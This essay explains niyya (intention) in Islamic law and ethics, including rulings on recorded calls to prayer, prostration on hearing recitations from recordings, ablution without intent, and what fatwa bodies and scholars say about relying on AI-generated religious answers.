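# Intention (niyya) in Islamic law and ethics, and decisions carried out by machines

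## What niyya is and what jurists use it for

Niyya is Arabic for "intention". In Islamic law and ethics, it means the purpose in a person's heart to do a particular act and, if the act is worship, to do it for God. Muslim jurists consider niyya when deciding what a person has done, whether the act fulfills a duty, and whether it earns reward or blame. They worked out the details over several centuries as part of fiqh, the body of Islamic law, mostly within the four Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), which disagree on many points but accept one another as legitimate.

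The classical writers usually had in mind a human being who does the act in person. They knew of awkward cases, such as a sleeper who breaks something or a dog that catches game for its owner. Newer ones include recorded calls to prayer, automatic alms payments and AI agents that buy goods. Why each case is awkward depends on what the jurists took niyya to be.

### The saying about intentions

Nearly every discussion of niyya starts from one hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. In paraphrase, it reads: Actions are only by intentions, and each person has only what he intended. If someone emigrated for God and His Messenger, his emigration was for God and His Messenger. If he emigrated for worldly gain or to marry a woman, his emigration was for that.

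The emigration is the hijra, the early Muslims' move to Medina, which the Prophet reached in 622. It meant leaving home and property behind, and Mian (2022), in *Agents of Grace*, describes it as an act of loyalty to the new community. Two men who made the same journey could therefore have done different things, depending on their motives. The fourteenth-century Hanbali scholar Ibn Rajab, in *On Actions Are According To Their Intention*, calls the man who came for gain a trader and the man who came for a wife a suitor, and says that neither is an emigrant.

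Ibn Rajab also thinks that the two opening clauses make separate points. The first, "Actions are only by intentions," means that an act is sound or corrupt depending on the intention that produced it. The second, "Each person has only what he intended," is about what the person can expect from God for the act. If he intended something merely permissible, the act is permissible and he gets neither reward nor punishment. Other scholars read the first clause differently, because the Arabic leaves unstated which aspect of actions depends on intentions.

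Al-Bukhari (died 870) placed this saying at the start of his hadith collection, the one Sunnis respect most, as a sort of introduction. Al-Shafi'i, founder of the Shafi'i school, called it a third of all knowledge and said it plays a part in seventy sections of the law. Abu Dawud, another collector, sifted half a million reports and thought four of them were enough for a person's religion, the first of which was this saying.

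'Umar ibn al-Khattab, the second caliph, reported this important hadith, and in the version in Ibn Majah's *Kitab al-Zuhd* he did so while addressing the people. Even so, only one early line of transmission satisfied the hadith specialists, running from 'Umar to 'Alqama ibn Waqqas, then to Muhammad ibn Ibrahim al-Taymi, and then to Yahya ibn Sa'id al-Ansari. After Yahya, the number of narrators rises to more than two hundred by one count and seven hundred by another. The specialists agreed that the saying is authentic because they trusted the men in the chain. Islam.wiki's *Commentary on the Forty Hadith of al-Nawawi* describes both al-Taymi, who died in 738, and Yahya as well known and trustworthy. The principle also has support in the Quran, where God does not hold people to careless oaths, only to those their hearts intended.

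The story usually told with the hadith is less well attested. A man proposed to a woman named Umm Qays, who refused to marry him unless he emigrated. He emigrated, they married, and people nicknamed him the emigrant of Umm Qays. Many later scholars say this prompted the Prophet's words. Ibn Rajab found a report about the man but no sound source connecting him with the saying, and he thought the wording of one version suggested that the marriage happened after the Prophet's death. According to Islam.wiki, Ibn Hajar, the fifteenth-century commentator on al-Bukhari, granted that the saying fits the man but found nothing in the report to show that he prompted it. This matters little for the law, but it makes the marriage in the hadith safer to read as an illustration than as a verdict on a real person.

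### What kind of state it is

The most influential account of niyya as a state of mind comes from the theologian and jurist Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (1058–1111), in the thirty-seventh book of his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*. The seventeenth-century Shi'i scholar Fayd Kashani reworked that book in *On Intention* (English translation 2018) and kept most of its argument. In this account, niyya, will (irada) and purpose (qasd) are three words for one state of the heart, which lies between knowledge and action.

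According to this argument, a voluntary act needs knowledge, will and strength, in that order. Knowledge stirs the will, and the will puts the strength of the limbs to work. For example, someone who does not recognise a thing as food cannot set out to eat it. A sick man may know that a dish would do him good and still have no appetite for it. Another man may recognise the food and want it but be unable to move his limbs. Intention is the will in this sequence, so the paralysed man has it even though he cannot eat, while the sick man does not.

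This separates niyya from wishes and passing thoughts. Mian draws attention to al-Ghazali's distinction between the aim that attracts a person and the object that the person actually intends. Somebody may long for a forbidden pleasure, know that it is harmful, and never make it his object. Ibn Rajab reports that scholars who distinguished wanting from intending held that a person can want God to forgive him but cannot intend it, because people intend only their own acts. A passing thought does not meet the definition given by the fifteenth-century scholar al-Suyuti, quoted on Islam.wiki, that intention is a driving force in the heart towards what a person sees as suiting his ends.

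A person can recite an intention without having one. *Revival of Religious Learnings*, an abridged English version of al-Ghazali's book, compares a worshipper who recites his intention with an absent mind to someone who declares a love he does not feel. It also reports that the early scholar Ibn Sirin did not join the funeral prayer for the preacher Hasan al-Basri because the intention had not yet arisen in him. On this view, people cannot produce a niyya on demand. Ibn Rajab reports that Ibn 'Umar, the caliph's son, heard a pilgrim announce his intention aloud and asked him whether he was informing the people, since God already knew.

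Niyya differs from resolve mainly in timing. A person may resolve in the morning to pray at night, but the niyya of the prayer accompanies the prayer itself. Jurists disagree about how closely the two must coincide. Muzakkir (2025), in *A Critical Study on The Juridical Position of Intention in Prayer*, reports that some require the intention to coincide exactly with the opening words, "God is greatest", while others allow a slight gap. An unfulfilled resolve still has some value before God. During the expedition to Tabuk in 630, the Prophet told his companions that men kept in Medina by poverty or disability were with them by their good intention and shared in the reward.

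Al-Ghazali sorts motives into four patterns, in effect by asking what the person would have done if a motive were absent. A man who runs from a wild animal has one motive. A man who gives money to a poor relative may have two motives, each sufficient alone, if he would also have given to a poor stranger and to a rich relative. If he would have refused both, neither motive is sufficient alone, and he gives only because the recipient is both poor and related to him. In the last pattern, one motive is sufficient and another helps, as when someone who would have prayed anyway finds it easier with people watching. Al-Ghazali calls that a taint. Sincerity (ikhlas) is the absence of any such mixture. Taken literally, the word would also fit a man who acts only to show off, since his motive is unmixed, but religious writers reserve it for acts done for God alone.

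Jurists use intention differently from psychologists. *A Comparative Analysis of the Concept of Intention (Niyyah)* (Ahmad Najib, Md Sawari and Suhaimi, 2025) compares niyya with the Theory of Planned Behaviour, a standard model in social psychology in which an intention predicts what a person will do. In fiqh, the jurist usually starts with an act that has already been done and considers the intention behind it to determine what the act was and what it is worth.

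### Telling one act from another

Ibn Rajab noticed that scholars used the word niyya in two senses. For the mystics and most of the earliest Muslims, it meant whom a person acts for. Jurists used it to tell apart acts that look the same from outside.

Jurists sometimes use niyya to tell worship from habit. A Muslim must wash the whole body after sexual intercourse before praying, but may also take the same bath to cool off on a hot day. People go without food for their health, because they are unable to eat, or to give up their appetites for God's sake, and only the last is a fast.

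In other cases the act is plainly worship, but it is unclear which act of worship it is. The noon and afternoon prayers have the same number of cycles of standing, bowing and prostration. A day's fasting may belong to Ramadan, fulfil a vow, or make amends for a serious wrong. Money given to a poor person may be zakat (the obligatory alms), an expiation or a voluntary gift, and the payment looks the same in each case.

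How specific the intention must be affects, for example, how many prayers a man must perform if he knows he missed one of the day's five but cannot remember which. According to one report, Ahmad ibn Hanbal, after whom the Hanbali school is named, let a worshipper intend simply the obligatory prayer of the moment, without naming it. Under that rule the man needs only three prayers: one of two cycles in case he missed dawn, one of three in case he missed sunset, and one of four that will serve for noon, afternoon or night. If he had to intend each prayer by name, he would need all five.

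Some jurists require less of intention when an act does not need to be distinguished from others. Some held that a bare intention to fast is enough in Ramadan, because no other fast can be kept that month. Zolfaghartalab and Khaledian, in *Qa'ede-ye feqhi (al-umur bi-maqasidiha)*, a set of Persian lecture slides, give the general rule that acts of worship do not require intention if they resemble no everyday act and nobody could confuse them with another act. This is awkward, because if the only purpose of intention were to distinguish acts, some other mark might do just as well as a state of the heart, as the calendar partly does for Ramadan.

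### Powers on intent as part of the act

In *Intent in Islamic Law*, the American scholar of religion Powers (2006) gives a reason to think that intention does more than sort acts. Drawing on medieval Sunni rule books on ritual, commerce, the family and crime, Powers argues that the jurists treat intent as a definitive element of many of the actions they regulate. In ritual, as Yahia (2006) summarises in a review of the book, intention turns an undifferentiated flow of gestures and postures into acts of obedience to God. A man who stands, bows and prostrates without intention has not prayed at all. Yahia adds that the intention running through the movements distinguishes the worshipper from an automaton.

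Powers argues that ritual in particular needs this because the worshipper does not design the rite. Its words and movements are already fixed, so anyone could go through them, and in praying he gives up part of his will to follow them. Yet he also has to will the prayer, so the jurists want him to commit himself beforehand. Powers borrows the philosopher John Searle's distinction between a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, and an intention in action, which guides the movement as it happens. On this reading, the jurists do not accept an intention in action alone.

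Defining an act is different from judging the motive for it, so whether a man prayed the noon prayer is a separate question from whether he did so to impress his neighbours. Powers argues that the niyya of the rule books is not just sincerity, and the rules on washing support him. Al-Shafi'i and most of Ahmad's followers accept the ritual washing of someone who also wanted to cool down, because he intended the washing and his extra purpose was harmless. But a motive can sometimes invalidate an act that the person otherwise intended correctly. Ibn Rajab holds that an act of worship is void if the wish to show off enters its fundamental parts, and he knows of no early authority who disagreed.

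Outside ritual, the role of intention varies more. In contracts, some jurists look only at what the parties said. In inheritance, intention has no role. In criminal law, it affects how grave the offence is, but judges have to infer it from outward signs such as the means used. Powers concluded that a single theory of intent for all of fiqh would be premature. Another review of *Intent in Islamic Law* (2007) points out that the same jurist may use one word for the intention to pray and a different one for the intention behind a killing. The English word "intention" covers both, so it can make the jurists look more uniform than they were.

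Yahia faults Powers for relying on handbooks, for leaving out works of legal theory and legal maxims, and for leaning on one philosopher. Yahia also asks why jurists require niyya to last until the end of prayer if it is only a decision at the start. Powers replies that the worshipper only has to avoid switching to another object halfway through. Yahia doubts that this is enough and thinks that niyya also involves sustained attention. Both views are compatible with the claim that intent defines the act, but the disagreement matters for anything a person sets going and then leaves. Somebody might be able to intend once and walk away if a single decision at the start is sufficient, but not if niyya is a kind of attention, because walking away would end it.

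### Rulings on conduct and rulings of legal effect

Intention has limited power over an act. Al-Ghazali divides acts into obedience, disobedience and what is permitted, and denies that a good intention can make an act of disobedience right. Stealing is still theft when the thief means to feed the poor. *On Intention Part II* (2021), a further excerpt from Fayd Kashani's version, gives the example of someone who builds a mosque or a school with unlawful money, and treats the wish to do good by such means as an additional wrong. Permitted acts, such as eating or putting on scent, can become devotion if a person does them for God.

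Jurists classify every act of an accountable person (mukallaf) as obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked or forbidden. These five rulings bear on what God will reward or punish, and they presuppose somebody whom God can address. An accountable person is a sane adult; Muzakkir notes that the duty to pray falls on Muslims who have reached maturity and are of sound mind. For al-Ghazali, the decisive human trait is reason, which makes people fit to receive commands. In *Gazzâli'ye Göre Niyet Eğitiminin Mahiyeti*, Gündüz (2019) explains that al-Ghazali considers an act truly someone's own only if it comes from that person, by choice and will, and the person knows what he is willing.

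Jurists also issue rulings of legal effect, which make one thing the cause of another, a condition for it or a bar to it. Confusing the two types of ruling causes much trouble. The noon prayer becomes due because the sun has passed its highest point. Ritual purity is a condition of valid prayer. Damaging someone's property creates a debt, and killing a relative can bar the killer from inheriting. Some of these triggers are human acts, but the sun also changes people's legal position every day, though it cannot form intentions or sin.

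Intention appears in rulings of this second type. The Shafi'i school counts it as a pillar of prayer, meaning one of its parts. The other three schools call it a condition, a requirement outside the prayer itself, like purification. In practice, all four agree that a prayer is invalid without it. A prayer can therefore be obligatory as a matter of conduct and invalid as a matter of legal effect. Someone who goes through the motions of an obligatory prayer without the intention still owes the prayer.

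Muzakkir cites a maxim of the legal theorists that there is no reward without intention, and infers that no human act is praiseworthy or blameworthy unless intention accompanies it. Al-Ghazali suggests why. He holds that the point of worship is to change the heart, and that what the limbs do affects the heart only when the mind is present, so an act done without intention has no spiritual effect, however correct it looks. For example, someone who strokes an orphan's head with tenderness becomes more tender, while someone who does it absent-mindedly does not.

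An act that earns no reward may still be useful, however. In the Quran, God promises a great reward to those who urge charity or make peace between people, if they do it to please Him. Ibn Rajab says that if they do it for some other reason, the act is still good because other people benefit, but it brings them no good and no reward. Prayer and fasting normally benefit only the worshipper, so no good remains if he performs them for worldly advantage. This gives at least one classical basis for saying that an act can do good even when the one who did it earns nothing. But Ibn Rajab's peacemaker does have an intention, even if it is the wrong one, and the argument would have to be extended to cover something that had none.

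Later jurists condensed the whole subject into a maxim, al-umur bi-maqasidiha, "matters are by their purposes". It is one of five general maxims they drew from detailed study of the law; another is "harm must be removed". Zolfaghartalab and Khaledian tie it directly to the hadith and give a companion version for commerce, that purposes and meanings count in contracts, not words and forms. Jurists who hold the parties to their spoken words find the commercial version harder to apply.

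The maxim presupposes that somebody has a purpose. Two questions arise when a sleeping person or a dog acts, or when a program does the work. Can something done without intention be a moral act, or is it only an event that has legal effects and sometimes benefits people? And when a machine carries out an act, must a human being supply the intention and accept the act as his own?

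## Recorded calls to prayer and religious answers written by AI

The call to prayer (adhan) is both an announcement and an act of worship. A muezzin gives it when the time for each of the five daily prayers begins. A recording would be enough for the announcement alone, but in 1986 (19 Rajab 1406 AH) the fiqh council of the Muslim World League ruled that playing one in a mosque at prayer time is impermissible and does not fulfil the call. The council was holding its ninth session in Mecca, according to IslamQA.info. It told Muslims to give the call live for every prayer in every mosque.

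### The council's reasons

In *AlKafi 1373*, the Malaysian Mufti of the Federal Territories lists the council's arguments, one of which is based on intention. According to this argument, intention is a condition of the call to prayer, so a call by someone insane or drunk is void because he does not intend it. A recording has no intention either, so a recorded call is also void.

The council also cited the Prophet's command in one hadith that "one of you" should give the call when the time for prayer comes. 'Atiyya Saqr, writing for Egypt's fatwa office, took "one of you" to mean a living person who is present at the time. Saudi Arabia's Permanent Committee, which issues fatwas, also relied on the Prophet's command and added that a command normally creates an obligation.

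The council also argued from custom. Muslims have given the call live since the first year after the hijra, even in places with many mosques, and the call is a public sign that distinguishes a Muslim country from others. The council's last argument was that the call is worship done with the body. It quoted Ibn Qudama, a medieval Hanbali jurist, who held that one man may not continue another's call, because two people cannot share a call any more than they can share a prayer. *Fiqh of Contemporary Issues in Worship*, an Arabic work, adds that only revelation can establish a form of worship, so a taped call has no standing and may be a blameworthy innovation.

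These arguments exclude different things. If engineers built a machine that really intended to call people to prayer, the argument from intention would no longer apply, but the machine would still not be "one of you" and would still have no precedent. Only the argument from intention excludes a sober man who says the words aloud just to test his voice, since he is one of the community and uses his own body.

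On its own, the argument from intention is weaker than it looks. When a drunk man gives the call, nobody involved intends it. But a mosque employee who presses play at noon is sane and sober and means to call people to the noon prayer, and the muezzin presumably intended something too when he recorded the call. The council's conclusion follows only if the intention must belong to the person who performs the call, while he performs it. Ibn Qudama's rule that one man cannot finish a call another began can supply this premise, since it is hard to see how one man could then provide the voice and another the intention.

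The call also may not need an intention. Some jurists exempt unmistakable acts of worship, and the call might qualify, since people do not shout these words from a minaret for everyday purposes. A council that relied on intention alone would have had to address this, but this council had other arguments and could reject the tape either way.

### Parrots, echoes and sleepers

Jurists considered voices without intention long before sound recording existed. Certain verses of the Quran mention prostration, and a Muslim who recites or hears one of them prostrates. The Mufti of the Federal Territories, in *Al-Kafi #1293*, explains that Hanafis consider this obligatory, while Shafi'is and Hanbalis strongly recommend it. Jurists therefore had to decide what counts as recitation, including whether a listener should prostrate if the verse comes from a parrot, an echo or a man talking in his sleep.

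Hamza Karamali, a teacher at the online SunniPath Academy, bases his answer on the Shafi'i manual *Bushra al-Karim*. Sound counts as recitation only if whoever makes it intends to say and recite the words, so a parrot, a sleeper and an mp3 player only make noise. Karamali warns that one edition of the manual misprints the word on which the whole rule depends, giving *maqsura* instead of *maqsuda*, "intended".

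Hanafis reason differently, and their reasoning varies. Ibn Adam (2004), in *Sajdah Tilawah due to Listening on Audio Recording*, quotes the twelfth-century jurist al-Kasani, who denied that a parrot or an echo recites at all. He held that an insane person does recite, but not properly, because he is not competent to judge for himself. Azam, in *Is Prostration Necessary if One Hears the Recording of a Verse*, sets the minimum at a child who can discern what he is doing. Such a child is not yet an accountable person, so the test requires only modest understanding. In *Prostration of recital from a recording*, Azam also exempts from prostration anyone who hears the verse from a sleeper.

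Other Hanafis disagree about the sleeper. Makada, in *Hearing an aayah of sajdah on a tape or CD*, quotes *al-Fatawa al-Hindiyya*, a large Hanafi compilation from Mughal India. It gives as the sound view that anyone who hears a sleeper recite the verse must prostrate. The sleeper must prostrate too if someone later tells him what he recited. When a drunk recites the verse, both he and anyone who hears him must prostrate. Makada's English answer exempts someone who hears the verse from an insane person, but the quoted Arabic passage requires a sane adult Muslim to prostrate in that case. A Shi'i manual, *Obligatory Sajdahs in the Holy Qur'an*, has much the same rule for sleepers and the insane.

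The table shows whether the listener should prostrate. A dash means that there is no ruling on the case.

| Where the verse comes from | Karamali (Shafi'i) | ibn Adam, following al-Kasani (Hanafi) | Arabic text quoted by Makada (Hanafi) | Azam (Hanafi) | *Obligatory Sajdahs in the Holy Qur'an* (Shi'i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | No | No | No | No | — |
| Echo | — | No | No | No | — |
| Sleeper | No | — | Yes | No | Yes |
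| Insane person | — | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recording | No | No | No (Makada's answer) | No | No |
| Live broadcast | — | Yes | — | — | Yes |

Karamali treats a sleeper's recitation and a recording alike, as one would expect if the lack of intention were the only problem. But the jurists who accept a sleeper's recitation still reject a recording. They seem to require a human reciter, whatever is going on in his mind. The Saudi scholar al-Muslih (2007) gives another reason. A recording only relays a voice, and the reciter is not prostrating at that moment, so the listener has nobody to join in prostration.

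The Mufti of the Federal Territories, however, recommends prostration for someone who hears a recitation on a car radio, laptop or television. He follows the Egyptian mufti Hasanayn Makhluf, who compared the radio to hearing someone recite behind a wall. The comparison suits a live broadcast better than a recording, because the person behind the wall is reciting at that moment. The same office rejects a recorded call to prayer, which is compatible with its position on prostration. The listener prostrates with his own intention, and the sound is only the occasion for his act, as the sun is for the noon prayer, whereas the recorded call is supposed to be the act of worship itself.

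Recordings can also convey one person's intention to another. Makada says that someone who receives the Muslim greeting of peace in a voicemail must return it, as he must when it comes in a letter or an email. The sender meant the greeting for him, and the machine only delayed it. On that reasoning, it is unclear whether a greeting generated by a chatbot must be returned, because it may have no sender.

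### Prayer behind a broadcast

Muslims who pray together follow an imam, and Covid-19 kept many of them out of mosques. In February 2023, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled in *Sharia Ruling on Salat behind Telephone, Radio, and Television* (2023) that nobody may follow an imam in prayer through a voice or image on a telephone, radio or television, however near the imam is. The academy belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and is separate from the council that ruled on recorded calls.

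The academy required the imam and the congregation to be in the same place at the same time, physically or in the judgement of the law. Worshippers must be able to see the imam, or someone who can see him, and must hear his "God is greatest" directly for at least part of the prayer. The academy also feared that people would stop attending and looking after mosques, and that the fellowship of communal prayer would weaken.

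Ibn Adam holds that a broadcast can prompt a prostration but cannot form a congregation, because a congregation consists of people in one place. His reasoning does not rely on intention, which would hardly have changed the result. The imam on the screen and the worshipper at home both intend to pray, yet the worshipper is still not praying behind him.

Rulings on devices used in worship can change. Fazal (2026) recounts in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* how a twentieth-century Hanafi mufti in South Asia first ruled that using a loudspeaker invalidated a prayer. He later allowed it, though he still discouraged it.

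A robot imam could stand at the front of the mosque where everybody could see and hear it, so the academy's conditions about place, sight and hearing would not exclude it. But Abdelnour (2025), a theologian at Oxford and al-Azhar, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* that leading prayer requires intention, consciousness of God and humble reverence, all of which presuppose a conscious believer. An imam or preacher is also a moral example to the community. Abdelnour therefore considers it a category mistake to think that AI could lead prayer or give the Friday sermon, however well it recites.

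### What fatwa bodies say about AI

A fatwa is a mufti's answer to a question about Islamic law, and the person who asked is free to accept or reject it. Within seconds, a chatbot can produce text that reads like a fatwa. Most of the fatwa bodies and muftis who have commented say that a mufti may use AI for research, but that nobody may treat it as a mufti.

In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta replied to someone who often asked AI applications religious questions. The office considers AI permissible in itself and judges each use by its purpose, but it forbids relying on AI for a fatwa. The answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings. The applications follow no sound method for deriving rulings, and they cannot assess the information they start from or take account of customs and circumstances, which change from place to place. Dar Al-Ifta published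 the Arabic original on 22 September 2025 under the name of Egypt's mufti, Nazir Ayyad.

Ayyad's predecessor, Shawqi Allam, reached a similar view in a paper for the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which Fazal summarises. Allam permits using AI as an aid because it saves time and effort, but he does not permit handing the role of mufti to a robot. He thinks a robot cannot understand the particular case, classify it under the right heading of law, determine when a ruling applies generally, or allow for local custom.

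Egyptian officials have repeatedly warned against treating AI as a religious authority. In July 2026 Mustafa Abd al-Karim, an adviser to the mufti, told a television audience that chatbots are only a research aid, and compared relying on unqualified people in religion to relying on them in medicine, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto. On 1 December 2026 the newspaper Al-Shorouk published a statement by the head of the Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs that AI tools are not an approved religious reference. Dar al-Ifta has also ruled against relying entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, according to the iAfrica article *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT*.

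Al-Sharif (2026), a researcher writing on the website of Jordan's national fatwa department, puts more weight on responsibility. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* allows a mufti to use AI to collect opinions, index evidence and search old fatwas. But a fatwa cannot be attributed to AI, and the mufti bears the whole religious responsibility. He must review everything the software produces and tell the questioner that the fatwa comes from human reasoning. He may not pass on a ruling whose context and effect he does not understand.

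Most of these objections are about competence, so they depend on how good the software is. The Egyptian fatwa qualifies its claim that no program matches human flexibility with the words "until now". If a future system answered more accurately than most muftis, the case against it would need other grounds.

Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i, required a mufti to be an adult Muslim who is trustworthy, free of the causes of sin, sound of mind and alert. According to Fazal, jurists relaxed the intellectual requirements over time. Up to the eleventh century, they generally expected a mufti to be capable of independent legal reasoning. Al-Amidi later accepted a jurist who could apply the methods of an existing school. Ibn al-Salah accepted a mere follower of others' opinions if nobody better was available. Ibn Daqiq al-'Id thought strict requirements caused hardship, and accepted anyone who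 was upright and knew the school well.

By the end of this process, a mufti could mainly transmit other people's rulings, roughly as a good chatbot might, but he still had to be upright. Al-Qarafi compared the mufti to a translator conveying his patron's words, and people who cannot read the original have reason to care whether the translator is honest. Intention can matter here as part of the mufti's character. A Saudi seminar paper by Yusuf bin Sa'id lists sincerity towards God and a right intention first among the ethics of giving fatwas online, before knowledge. This is a weaker claim than saying that an answer is void without an intention behind it. None of the fatwa bodies makes the argument about AI that the Mecca council made about tapes.

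### McGrail's interviews in Singapore

McGrail, an anthropologist at Leiden University, asked Muslims in Singapore about "Doa.com", a short story by Hassan Hasaa'Ree Ali (*AI, Authority, and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, 2024). In the story, a young man visits his parents' graves, where a machine normally sells a smart card that recites prayers on the visitor's behalf. The machine is broken, and he finds that he cannot pray without it.

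Some people told McGrail that this could never happen. Others had already been to funerals where a CD or a Spotify playlist supplied the prayers. A third group saw nothing wrong with such tools, since Muslims had long used radios and loudspeakers. One person thought generative AI was different from a radio because of niyya. Someone listening to the call to prayer on the radio can know that the person at the other end had the right intention. There was no such assurance with ChatGPT, because it was trained on books, Wikipedia and Reddit, and its opinions came without sources.

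McGrail and colleagues also surveyed fifty Singaporean Muslims. Several argued that even a humanlike AI could not convert to Islam, partly because it would have no soul and no genuine convictions. The paper does not give the exact number, and fifty people in one city cannot show what Muslims in general believe, so the study is more useful as a record of their reasoning. The complaint about sources is now out of date, because chatbots that search the web often link to what they find. Links let readers check claims, but the answer still has no author with a niyya.

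The religious teachers McGrail interviewed were less troubled. They suggested treating ChatGPT's answers as a starting point and then researching them in traditional sources. If the user does that, McGrail writes, "the locus of intention returns to the user", and nobody has to worry about ChatGPT's niyya.

### An intending author or an intending adopter

The teachers assume that a text needs no author with an intention, as long as the person using it has an intention. Muslim worship partly supports this. A person who recites the Quran in prayer did not compose it, and the muezzin did not write the call to prayer. On Karamali's account, the recitation in prayer counts because the person reciting means to say the words.

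A preacher who reads out a sermon drafted by a chatbot still stands in front of the congregation, speaks with his own voice and, if he has understood the draft and agrees with it, means what he says. Abdelnour's objections to a machine in the pulpit do not obviously apply to him. They would begin to apply if he had not read the text beforehand, or if it professed a devotion he did not feel.

The teachers' reply fails for the taped call. The mosque employee adopts the recording, means well and presses play at the right minute, but the council still rejects the call because a person has to perform it. Adoption is enough when the adopter still has to perform the act himself, such as preaching the sermon or issuing the fatwa, but not when the machine's output is supposed to be the act.

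Abdelnour denies that AI could develop a theology of its own, because he regards theology as a spiritual and moral pursuit as well as an intellectual one. In his view, it requires love of God, fear of judgement and hope of mercy, while AI works by statistical pattern recognition without consciousness or intentionality. Even if language models could have intentions in some weaker sense, this would matter little to his argument, since he thinks theology requires a relationship with God.

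But "theology" can also mean a set of claims and arguments on a page. A hypocrite might write a correct proof that God is one, and a sincere student could learn from it. The hypocrite's motive would affect his own standing before God, not whether the proof works. Similarly, Ibn Rajab's insincere peacemaker earns no reward, though others benefit. If so, Abdelnour is right that a machine cannot engage in theology as he defines it, but a machine might still write theology that a believer could accept and use.

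When AI drafts a fatwa, the task left to the mufti is judgement. If he reads the draft, checks the sources and considers the questioner's situation, he is issuing his own fatwa, much as if a research assistant had prepared it. If he forwards the draft unread, it is hard to say what he has made his own beyond the decision to send it (a worry that also arises when officers approve targets chosen by software). Al-Sharif's rule against relaying a ruling without understanding it would apply to him.

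The ordinary user, whom the teachers had in mind, is in a worse position than the mufti. People usually ask for a fatwa because they cannot work out the answer themselves, and telling them to check the chatbot against traditional sources gives them part of the mufti's job. They can rely on a human mufti's learning and honesty, and he takes responsibility for what he tells them, but no mufti takes responsibility for an answer they get directly from a chatbot. At a conference in Cairo in August 2025, the mufti of Chad, Ahmad al-Nur al-Hallu, listed the loss of religious responsibility among the main challenges of AI, Fazal reports.

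The user can supply an intention, such as a sincere wish to fast correctly for God's sake, and the fast that follows is hers. But her sincerity does not make the chatbot's answer correct, and she may not be able to tell whether it is. One of the teachers told McGrail that users need to learn to question and cross-check what they read, partly offline. McGrail doubts this will be easy, because people turn to ChatGPT for instant answers and checking takes time.

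## Washing without intending to

A Muslim has to be ritually pure before praying. If he has slept, used the toilet or broken wind since he last washed, he performs an ablution (wudu), in which he washes his face, his arms up to the elbows and his feet up to the ankles, and wipes his head. Suppose a man who needs an ablution gets caught in a downpour, or somebody pushes him into a river. Water runs over every part of him that an ablution covers, but he is thinking about getting dry, not about prayer. The Sunni schools disagree about whether he can now pray without performing an ablution.

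Hanafis say that rain can give a man a valid ablution even if he did not intend to wash. Their manuals give three conditions: water reaches all the skin that he must wash, nothing breaks the ablution while it is going on, and nothing such as wax keeps the water off. The rain has to be heavy, because washing means that water flows over the skin and drips from it. The order in which the parts get wet does not matter. None of these conditions concerns intention, which Hanafis consider a sunna, a practice of the Prophet that earns reward but is not obligatory. Qufi, a Hanafi teacher, says the same of the full bath that follows sexual intercourse: without intention the bath is valid but earns no reward.

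The other three schools follow Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who all required an intention, so on their view the man has to wash again. In the Shafi'i school, according to SeekersGuidance's *What are the things deemed fitlhy in the Hanafi school?*, the intention must be in the heart as the person washes his face, though it is enough if he knows at that moment that he is performing the obligatory ablution. A Shafi'i might form the intention in time as his head went under the water, even if his ablution failed on some other requirement.

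The closest classical case appears in a passage by Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century scholar from Muslim Spain, translated in the Renascence Foundation's *Intention for Ablution*. He describes a man who needs the full bath and goes into a well to fetch a bucket, where the water covers him. Muhammad ibn al-Hasan, a pupil of Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, thought the man was now pure. Abu Yusuf, another pupil, disagreed. Ibn Hazm uses this to argue that the Hanafis had no evidence for their position, but he does not give Abu Yusuf's reason. It may have concerned the still water of a well, in which case it would have little bearing on a river.

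### The missing word in the hadith

Both sides have to reconcile their rule with the saying that actions are only by intentions. The Arabic sentence has no verb, and read literally it seems to deny that any action happens without an intention, yet people often act absent-mindedly. Islam.wiki compares it to a saying that seems to deny that the Muslim community makes mistakes. Muslims still make mistakes, so that saying must be about something else, such as the blame for them.

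Commentators therefore supply a word. Ibn Hajar and al-Mubarakpuri, a modern Indian commentator, collected many of the proposed words, including the "correctness", "completeness" and "consideration" of actions. The choice of word affects the case of the man from the river.

| Reading | The man from the river | What else the reading requires |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are valid by intentions | He must wash again | Exceptions for acts such as returning a deposit |
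| Actions are complete by intentions | He may pray, but his ablution was deficient | A separate proof that prayer is void without intention |
| Actions are rewarded by intentions | He may pray, but gets no reward for the washing | A separate proof that prayer is void without intention |
| Actions come about by intentions (no word supplied) | He did not act, so the saying does not cover him | A separate rule for washing that merely happens to someone |

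The argument for supplying "valid" is that the sentence literally denies that unintended acts exist, so the best word to supply is the one closest to that denial. A void prayer is closer to no prayer than an unrewarded one is. This seems reasonable as a point about language, but the resulting rule covers too many acts. Ibn Rajab explains that scholars who read the saying this way have to exclude eating, drinking, dressing, and returning deposits or seized property, so they take "actions" to mean only the religious acts that require intention. Darul Uloom TT's *What is the opinion of the Hanafi Madhhab about this Hadith?* also restricts the saying to some actions. But if the hadith means that acts which need an intention to be valid are valid by intention, it cannot be used to decide whether washing is one of those acts.

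"Rewarded" needs no such exceptions. Both sides accept Muzakkir's maxim that there is no reward without intention, so the word makes the sentence true, and a Hanafi can say that nobody has to add more. But all four schools hold that a prayer without intention is void, and Hanafis cannot derive this from a hadith that is only about reward. They could appeal to the agreement of the jurists, or to the verse in which God commands people only to worship Him sincerely. However, Ibn Hazm uses the same verse against them. If it makes intention a condition of prayer, he can ask why it does not do the same for ablution.

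The last reading adds no word to the hadith. Islam.wiki favours it because every voluntary act is driven by an intention. Ibn Rajab presents it as one possibility, in which only the second clause of the hadith gives a legal judgement. He also reports that early authorities such as al-Tabari applied "actions" to everything people do. Ahmad seemed to agree, but his statement that he preferred an intention to come before prayer, fasting, alms or any other good deed sounds more like advice than a test of validity.

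On this reading, the hadith is about what people do, and being pushed into a river is not something the man did. The hadith would not cover a machine's output either, unless the machine had a will of its own.

### Ibn Rushd on devotion and cleaning

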